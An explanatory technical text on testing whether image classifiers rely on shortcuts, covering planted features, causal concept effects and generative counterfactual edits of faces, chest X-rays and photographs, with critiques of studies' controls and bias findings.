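Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can hide it and leave the anatomy visible. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes how Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators did this with X-rays of wrists and other parts of the arm. Such X-rays usually carry printed labels that mark left or right or identify the radiographer. Yi's team used 40,561 images to train three networks to tell normal from abnormal X-rays. A radiologist then inspected 500 heatmaps per network showing the areas the network emphasised.

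| Training images | AUC | Main emphasis in the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | Labels, in 89% |
| Labels under a black box | 0.857 | Anatomy, in 91% |
| Labels alone | 0.638 | Not reported |

The AUC of 0.638 shows that the labels contain some information about the diagnosis, but a network can reach 0.857 without them. Covering them may even have helped, though the gain of 0.013 is small enough that a different random seed might have produced it.

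The original network had an AUC of 0.844, but labels alone support an AUC of only about 0.64, so a good deal of its performance must have come from the bones. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the heatmaps that the network diagnosed patients mainly by their labels.

All three AUCs would be on the diagonal of a table like Sourget and colleagues', where the training and test images are masked the same way. To measure how much the original network used the labels, Yi's team would need to run it on X-rays once with the labels covered and once with a box of the same size over an empty corner instead.

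## Planting a feature so that its true effect is known

Yi's team had good reason to suspect the printed labels, but nobody knew how much their original network depended on them, so there was no correct answer to check a measurement against. Researchers can create a correct answer by adding an artificial feature, such as a coloured square, to the images. They decide which images get the square and how closely its presence follows the class label. They also keep a copy of each image without the square, so they can remove it without having to fill in the pixels it covered. A method that misjudges a planted square is unlikely to do better with a natural shortcut.

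### A different assignment in each split

Researchers can assign the planted feature differently in each split.

| Images | Assignment of the feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training, main networks | Tied to the label at a chosen strength | The network can learn it as a shortcut |
| Training, comparison networks | Absent, or unrelated to the label | The network has no reason to learn it |
| Validation | Equally common in every class | Development decisions do not reward the shortcut |
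| Test | Equally common in every class | Using the shortcut lowers accuracy |

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise ten kinds of clothing. They planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In training, the cue matched the clothing 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. As this match rate increased, accuracy rose on test images with the same match rate and fell on test images with random cues, so the networks had learned to use the cues.

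Another test adds the feature to images of a different class. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a patch appears on some of the dog photographs in training and on photographs of ships in testing. As more of the dog photographs had the patch in training, the network recognised fewer ships with the patch and fewer dogs without it.

If the validation images contained the same link as the training images, using them to decide when to stop training would favour networks that use the shortcut. However, developers can't balance validation images for a natural shortcut they don't know about, so these experiments are easier than real development.

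### Coloured bars

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect, which is the average treatment effect with a recognisable feature, or concept, as the treatment. For a classifier $f$, an image $I$ and a concept $C$ that is present (1) or absent (0),

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)].$$

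The $do$ notation means someone sets the concept to that value and changes nothing else. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, and these may differ in other ways. The method of adding the concept is part of the treatment, just as the fill is in a masking experiment.

Their simplest images each contain one red or green bar, which the network classifies as horizontal or vertical. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. After training, they recoloured each test bar, kept its position and width, and compared the two outputs. The network gave the same prediction for both colours, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero.

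Goyal and colleagues also tried TCAV, an existing method that finds a direction in the network's internal values corresponding to a concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for that class. Colour received the maximum score, 1.0, which they attribute to the correlation between colour and class. TCAV also counts the images whose output would rise, regardless of how much, so a tiny increase for every image is enough for a score of 1.0.

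A simpler comparison subtracts the network's average output for green bars from its average output for red bars, without recolouring anything. These are the results for other strengths of the link, with the output being the score for "horizontal":

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Simple comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
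| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The difference of 0.21 comes almost entirely from the data. If the two classes are the same size, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal. A network that always gets the orientation right and ignores colour would therefore still produce a difference of 0.20.

A correlation in the training data lets a network use a feature, but the network may not need it. With the 90/10 link, orientation is always right and colour is wrong for one bar in ten. With the 98/2 link, colour is wrong for only one bar in fifty, and the network did use colour.

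A planted feature's effect also depends on how hard the task is. Goyal and colleagues pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, which are hard to tell apart. When the object was in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, its effect was 0.13, whereas the same split had no effect with the bars. For scenes that were easy to tell apart, the networks tended not to use the object.

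### Recovering the known effects

Researchers can't recolour or remove most natural features so precisely. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and builds an image from such a list. Their network also takes the class and the concept as inputs, so it can build two images that should differ only in the concept.

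They used it to generate pairs of images and to edit real ones. For each pair, they drew a random list of numbers and used it to build one image with the concept and one without. For each edit, they compressed a real image, rebuilt it with the concept reversed, and compared the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images.

| Images | Share with the feature in each class | Known effect | Generated pairs | Edited images |
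|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The generated pairs were off by 0.03 on average and the edited images by 0.20. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the difference. The error may be larger for edited images because they have been through the autoencoder and the originals have not, so the comparison also includes any other changes the autoencoder made. A suitable sham control would be the same image rebuilt by the autoencoder with its concept unchanged.

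On coloured handwritten digits, both methods gave estimates close to the known effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094 on a scale with a maximum of 0.2. Every estimate was too high by 0.002 to 0.005. Goyal and colleagues also tested a meaningless feature, assigned at random, and estimated its effect at 0.003 when it should have been zero. The estimates were probably all slightly high because the measure for digits averages absolute differences, so small errors in either direction add up instead of cancelling.

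These results are good for simple changes, such as a new colour or an object of fixed size in a fixed place. They are weaker evidence about edits to faces or clinical images, where there is no exact effect to compare against.

### Forcing a network to use the feature

To test an importance map, researchers need a network that certainly uses the planted region. A strong link between the region and the label is not enough, as the bars show. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier set of images in which the background perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. A network trained on these images could do well using either the background or the animal alone, so it was wrong to assume that a correct map would highlight only the background.

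Their solution is to weaken the natural features by changing the labels. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that follows the new labels. With two classes, the expected accuracy without the planted feature is at most

$$\max(r,\, 1-r).$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the natural features are useless, and any network that does much better than 50% must be using the planted one.

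Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way on photographs of similar birds. The planted change was a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue, and 70 networks had a test accuracy above 95%. With accuracy that high, almost all the importance should have been in the altered region. When that region covered 40% of the image, SHAP, the best of five methods, put 69% of the importance there on average. A random map would put 40% there. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, although a network can use either.

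The random labels guarantee that the network uses the planted feature, because no other feature predicts them. The experiment can therefore test a map, but it doesn't show how much a network would use a watermark if it could also learn to recognise the birds.

### Noise and squares in medical images

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) planted one of three shortcuts in medical images but kept the real diagnoses. The classifiers had to detect air around the lung in chest X-rays and malignant lesions in skin images. The shortcuts were faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square in a random place. The researchers correlated the shortcut with the diagnosis in the training images but made it equally common in both classes in the validation and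 test images.

Their main measure is a gap in detection rates. A gap of 1 means that the network detected every diseased case when the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis, as it did in training, and none when it didn't. These are the average gaps for networks with ordinary training:

| Link in training | Chest, noise | Chest, fixed square | Chest, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
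|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The gaps mostly grew as the link got stronger, and they were already substantial at 75%. The networks in the top row could not have learned the shortcut. Squares barely affected them, but noise produced a gap of 0.41 on skin images, larger than the gaps after training with a 75% or 85% link. Unfamiliar noise evidently disrupts the network, so the gap for noise doesn't measure shortcut use alone.

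Even with a perfect link, some networks learned real signs of disease as well. Those trained on chest X-rays with moving squares had an AUC of 0.55 on the balanced test images, but 0.70 on images without squares. Networks trained without shortcuts had 0.75. The two figures for the shortcut networks are compatible. Suppose that a square always raises an image above those without one, and that the network ranks images at random when both have squares. The expected AUC is then

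$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.70) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50) = 0.55.$$

The last term covers pairs with one square, which the network gets right only when the square is on the diseased image. A network can therefore do poorly on balanced images even if it has learned something useful about the disease. But with noise, the AUC on clean chest images was only 0.49, so those networks had learned nothing useful about the disease.

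To remedy this, Boland and colleagues train a teacher network on a clean fifth of the images and push the main network's intermediate layers towards the teacher's predictions. With a perfect link, this lowered the gap on chest X-rays to 0.04 for moving squares and 0.38 for noise. The method needs clean images, which are easy to supply when the researchers planted the shortcut themselves.

### Planting a link without changing a pixel

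In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues created shortcuts by choosing which images to train on. For a network that detects blond hair, they selected 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. They did the same with sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and used a less extreme selection of brain scans. On balanced test images, one network was right about hair colour for only 21% of the group it did worst on.

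Their method, OSCAR, is meant to find where in the image the shortcut lies. It compares the network under test with a second network trained on balanced images and a third trained to predict sex. For each network, importance maps rank the regions of the image. OSCAR then measures how closely the first network's ranking matches the sex network's, after controlling for the balanced network's ranking. For one standard network, with the image divided into regions by a grid, this partial correlation was 0.96 for faces and 0.91 for chest X-rays. As Achara and colleagues added more exceptions to the training images, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces.

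For faces, sex could also be predicted from the networks' internal values, with an AUC of 0.98 for the network trained on skewed images and 0.97 for the one trained on balanced images. Yet only the network trained on skewed images did so badly on its worst group. Information can be present in a network, as in the data, without much affecting the predictions.

Achara and colleagues knew how strong the link was, but not which pixels revealed a person's sex, so they couldn't check OSCAR's locations directly. Their best evidence came from reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR had linked to the shortcut and increasing that of the regions linked to the task. This raised accuracy for the worst group of faces from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the same maps, which served as a sham treatment, left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, accuracy for the worst group rose only from 26% to 30%,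 and another type of network did slightly worse. They suspect the gain was small because the cues to sex are spread across an X-ray and fluid appears in different places in different patients.

### Easy to learn and easy to remove

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They drew images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was larger, a network relied on it too heavily, even if the square was the better predictor. They also proved, for a simplified model, that networks with a common nonlinear step favour more available features, while linear networks don't.

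A planted square of one colour, always in the same corner, is probably far easier for a network to detect than a subtle difference between two scanners. A network's heavy use of the square therefore doesn't show that it would use an equally predictive scanner difference as much. Boland and colleagues found a similar contrast among their own shortcuts. When they left the shortcut in just 5% of the teacher's diseased images, the remedy worked noticeably less well for noise and fixed squares, but for moving squares it still worked at 15%.

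Planted features can also make a remedy look better than it is. Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks on images with everything except the clothing hidden, which completely removes a square in the corner. This was the most effective remedy for squares and strongly linked backgrounds, but it helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing. The reported gains are also somewhat overstated, because the team chose each remedy's strength using the same test images it used to measure the gains.

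In Boland and colleagues' study, pasting patches from other images into the training images lowered the gap for moving squares on chest X-rays from 0.99 to 0.13, but the gap for noise stayed at 0.99. They also tried a less obvious shortcut, a slight change in brain shape in synthetic scans, with a link of 65% in every split, including validation. Their teacher method narrowed the gap there too, but it remained significantly larger than for a network trained on unbiased scans.

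## Changing one attribute of a face or an X-ray with a generative model

Researchers can add and remove a planted square exactly, but most features of interest are harder to change. Masking someone's hair shows how a network's predictions change when the hair is hidden, but not how they would change if the hair were longer, and a mask can't make a person look older. Generative models, which learn from many images to produce new ones, can lengthen hair, darken skin or add fluid around a lung. The result still looks like a photograph or an X-ray, unlike an image with a black rectangle in it.

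A generator may change other attributes along with the intended one, a problem called leakage. If most long-haired men in its training photographs had beards, it may add a beard when it lengthens a man's hair. The change in the classifier's output then combines the effects of the hair and the beard, so it isn't the causal concept effect of hair length. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, deliberately let related attributes change too. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency they report are therefore for combined changes that tend to occur together.

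### Eight versions of a face

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used portraits of members of six parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia to test commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) tests whether skin colour itself causes such errors. Its test faces come from StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a person who doesn't exist.

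1. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked.
2. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from $z$. This gave them a direction in which to change $z$ to increase that attribute.
3. From each of 1,000 random starting points, they generated eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
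4. They had people rate all 8,000 of these faces in the same way.

Five people gave each rating, which makes 520,000 ratings in total. At 1.2 cents each, they cost about $6,240.

To limit leakage, Balakrishnan and colleagues adjusted the directions. Suppose the linear model for attribute $k$ predicts a rating of $n_k \cdot z + b_k$. Moving $z$ a distance $\alpha$ in direction $v_j$, to change attribute $j$, changes the predicted rating of attribute $k$ by

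$$\alpha\,(n_k \cdot v_j).$$

They therefore chose each $v_j$ so that $n_k \cdot v_j = 0$ for every other attribute $k$. Before this adjustment, shortening a person's hair also made the face look more masculine, an effect that was much less noticeable afterwards. But the adjustment only keeps the linear models' predictions for the other attributes constant. The pictures can still change in ways that those models miss, including in attributes that nobody rated.

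The second round of ratings reduces the remaining leakage. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, Balakrishnan and colleagues counted the face as a man's. They also dropped faces that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. They then removed children and teenagers, who do not appear in the parliament portraits, leaving 5,335.

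This pruning weakens the design a little. If each face had the same independent chance of being dropped in the first round, only about 7% of the sets of eight would have stayed complete. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared error rates between groups of faces, not between versions of the same face, so their comparison is matched rather than paired.

### Two answers about skin colour

They trained two ResNet-50 networks to classify gender, each on a different public collection of faces. On the parliament portraits, both did significantly worse on dark-skinned women than on the other groups, as the commercial programs had. On the synthetic faces, skin colour made no consistent difference to the error rate among people of the same gender and hair length. The networks made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired women.

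To separate the attributes further, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a network misclassifies a face:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if the face has a given trait, such as short hair, and 0 otherwise. Balakrishnan and colleagues plot the coefficients on a scale from about −1.5 to 1.5. Facial hair has the largest, followed by gender, hair length, make-up and old age, while those for skin colour are the smallest and close to zero. Long and short hair have separate coefficients, so the effect of switching from one to the other is their difference. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by 2.7, which would raise an error rate from 10% to 23%.

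The parliament portraits and the synthetic faces can give different answers even if no one has made a mistake. In the portraits, hair length is related to skin colour, and almost no light-skinned women have short hair. Suppose a network misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 4% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. With invented shares of short hair, the error rates would be as follows.

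| Images | Dark-skinned women with short hair | Light-skinned women with short hair | Errors, dark-skinned women | Errors, light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 75% | 10% | 16% | 5.6% |
| Synthetic faces | 50% | 50% | 12% | 12% |

Both rows are correct. The top row shows that the network makes nearly three times as many errors on the dark-skinned women in these portraits. The bottom row shows that changing only their skin colour would not reduce those errors. Judging by the portraits, someone trying to fix the network might add more dark-skinned women to the training images. The results on synthetic faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour instead.

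The finding about skin colour is less secure than the one about hair. After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Earrings could help a network recognise dark-skinned women as women, and so hide a real effect of skin colour. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. The generator also often added beards when it lengthened men's hair, which may be why longer hair didn't cause more errors on men. They didn't test the commercial programs on synthetic faces, so the study can't show that hair length explains those programs' errors.

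The gender effect depends partly on the cut-off. At the usual 0.5, most errors were on women, but 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. The networks probably predicted "male" too often for these faces, and a different cut-off would exchange some errors on women for errors on men.

The average effect of changing an attribute depends on who is in the pictures. Balakrishnan and colleagues found, for example, that the effect of gender differed between children, adults and older people. They also argue that effects measured this way hold for any population, because they belong to the algorithm and not to the test images, but this assumes that each attribute always has the same effect.

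### Do these two faces belong to the same person?

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. From each of 100 starting points, they generated six faces, one man and one woman for each of three apparent races (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each face, which gave 10,200 images of 600 invented people.

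They formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. (Each original face had only 16 altered versions, which allows 9,600 distinct pairs. The figure of 12,000 seems to count each original paired with itself.)

Generated faces have no true identity to check against, so Liang and colleagues asked nine people whether each pair looked like the same person. They discarded the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. Including ratings of single images, they collected 555,000 human judgements.

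All three networks made the fewest errors on white faces. When the pose varied, one network did much worse on Black women than on other groups, and when age varied, all three did worst on Black men. Performance was more even across groups when the lighting varied, although one network was clearly worse on Black and East Asian women. Changes in pose and expression affected the networks more than changes in age and lighting.

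This doesn't contradict the 2020 result. The task is different, and so is the treatment, since changing a face's apparent race alters its features as well as its skin colour.

Leakage is harder to rule out here. Liang and colleagues found their directions for race and gender using labels from another network. Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided this because the labelling network's biases could affect the edits. The generator might also produce less varied faces for some groups, which would make different people harder to tell apart. The human judgements showed no clear differences between groups, which is some reassurance. But people tend to recognise faces from their own group better, and Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world.

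### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Researchers can edit chest X-rays to test whether one disease affects a network's prediction of another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod* by combining a generator of synthetic chest X-rays with a publicly available image editor. It takes a real X-ray and a short prompt, such as "hernia", and adds the finding. They did not use it to remove findings.

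To check the edits, Cooke and colleagues added each of eight findings separately to 100 X-rays with no reported abnormality. Two readers, who didn't know the prompts, each examined 400 of the 800 results and considered 93% realistic overall. The requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of images for six prompts, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped those two. The 93% figure may be too high because the readers had no real X-rays among the images for comparison.

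The readers also found considerable leakage. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images edited to show fluid in the lungs, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of images edited to show each of the other findings.

Cooke and colleagues then ran four existing networks on the original and edited X-rays. They converted each score to a percentile of the network's scores for a whole collection of X-rays and took the median change. Adding one finding tended to raise the scores for the others too. In Ark+, the least affected network, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues concluded that the networks use one disease as a shortcut to predicting another.

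Leakage probably doesn't explain all of this. If fewer than half of the edited images have an enlarged heart, a perfect heart detector's prediction should change for fewer than half of them, and the median change should be about zero. A more serious problem is that the originals had not been through the editor. Two of the networks strongly tended to predict fluid in the lungs for edited images whatever the prompt. This could be due to a shortcut or to traces of the editing, and a sham edit would help distinguish these explanations. Cooke and colleagues already had a suitable prompt, "no acute cardiopulmonary process", which they used to generate healthy X-rays but not as a control in this test.

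They also trained a new network on real X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and 136,000 synthetic ones. This table compares its AUCs with those of a public network trained only on real ChestX-ray14 images.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14, real only | ChestX-ray14, with synthetic | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
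| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The AUC rose for every finding on ChestX-ray14 and for five of the six on PadChest, though mostly by much less. In a repeat of the editing test, adding one finding no longer raised most of the other scores. The new network even tended to miss a finding when another was present, probably because each edited training image had only one added finding.

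The higher AUCs may come from extra training examples of rare findings, which is a simpler explanation than the removal of shortcuts. The two largest gains on ChestX-ray14 are for fluid in the lungs and hernias, the two rarest of the six findings there, with 268 and 191 images out of 64,628. The synthetic images added thousands of examples of each. The public network also came from a different team with its own training recipe. A fairer comparison would train two networks with the same recipe and the same number of synthetic examples of each disease, using edited versions of the same X-rays for one network and unrelated synthetic X-rays for the other.

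### Who looks better paid?

Vision-language models take an image and a question as input and reply in words. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations, such as doctors and cooks. They used an image editor to change only the face in each photograph, producing a man and a woman from each of five racial groups. An attribute check found the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the 480 resulting images.

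In one task, a model saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose who appeared to earn more. Chen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order reversed, and kept the answer only if the model chose the same person both times. The models mostly chose men over women, and often white men over everyone else. On average across pairs of groups, Gemini chose the favoured group about 93% of the time, and Qwen, the least one-sided of the four models with reported figures, about 88%. When asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, the models tended to choose women.

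Like the TCAV scores for the coloured bars, these percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked the models to pick a salary band for one photograph at a time. The models still gave men higher bands than women on average.

They also compared Gemini's answers on the edited photographs with its answers on VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs in which clothing and background vary. They measured how far the answers for each group differ from the answers for everyone. For salary, this difference was 80% smaller in the edited photographs for Black people and 92% smaller for Middle Eastern people, so much of the apparent racial disparity in the ordinary photographs may come from clothing and background. But for education, the difference for Black people was about twice as large in the edited photographs, so uncontrolled photographs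 can hide a disparity as well as exaggerate one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the image editor sometimes also changed a person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar. They present their results as disparities under this editing procedure, not as the effect of race or gender alone, which seems right.

### Combining edits with masks

Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBiaset*, used masks to measure some of the side effects of editing. They studied models that predict where a photograph was taken. A person in the foreground is weak evidence of location, since people travel. The researchers used an image editor to insert a person into 329 outdoor and urban scenes with known locations. They made 28 versions of each scene, covering seven racial groups, two genders and two kinds of clothing instruction.

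Four vision-language models placed between 58% and 83% of the original scenes within 2,500 km of their true location. With a person inserted, the range fell to between 43% and 69%. Accuracy fell more for three specialised systems, including GeoCLIP, which fell from 81.9% to 55.3%.

The inserted person also hides part of the scene, and the editor may alter the background. To measure these effects in GeoCLIP, Niccoli and colleagues blacked out the person in each edited image and applied the same mask to the original. They also blurred the inserted people's faces.

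| Image | Within 2,500 km | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 81.9% | |
| Original scene, person-shaped mask | 73.4% | 8.5 points |
| Edited scene, same mask | 72.7% | 0.7 points |
| Edited scene, face blurred | About 63.7% | 9.0 points |
| Edited scene | 55.3% | 8.4 points |

The masked original is a sham control for the masked edit, because the two differ only in what the editor did to the background. Their results differ by 0.7 points, or 1.9 with a grey mask, so changes to the background explain little of the total drop. The 8.5 points attributed to hiding part of the scene are less certain, because a black silhouette may itself disrupt GeoCLIP. If so, 8.5 is too high, and the combined effect of the visible person is larger than the 17.4 points in the last two rows.

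The table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from race, because any person in the foreground might distract the model. Blurring gives a hint, since it recovered 8 to 12 points for six of the racial groups but only 1.7 for white people.

Niccoli and colleagues also counted how often inserting a person moved a model's guess into the region they associated with that person's race. In the vision-language models, this happened for 16% to 24% of the guesses that started elsewhere. Some guesses would land there by chance, because inserting anyone makes the models less accurate. The existing images would be enough to estimate how many, since one could count how often inserting people of other races moves a guess into the same region.
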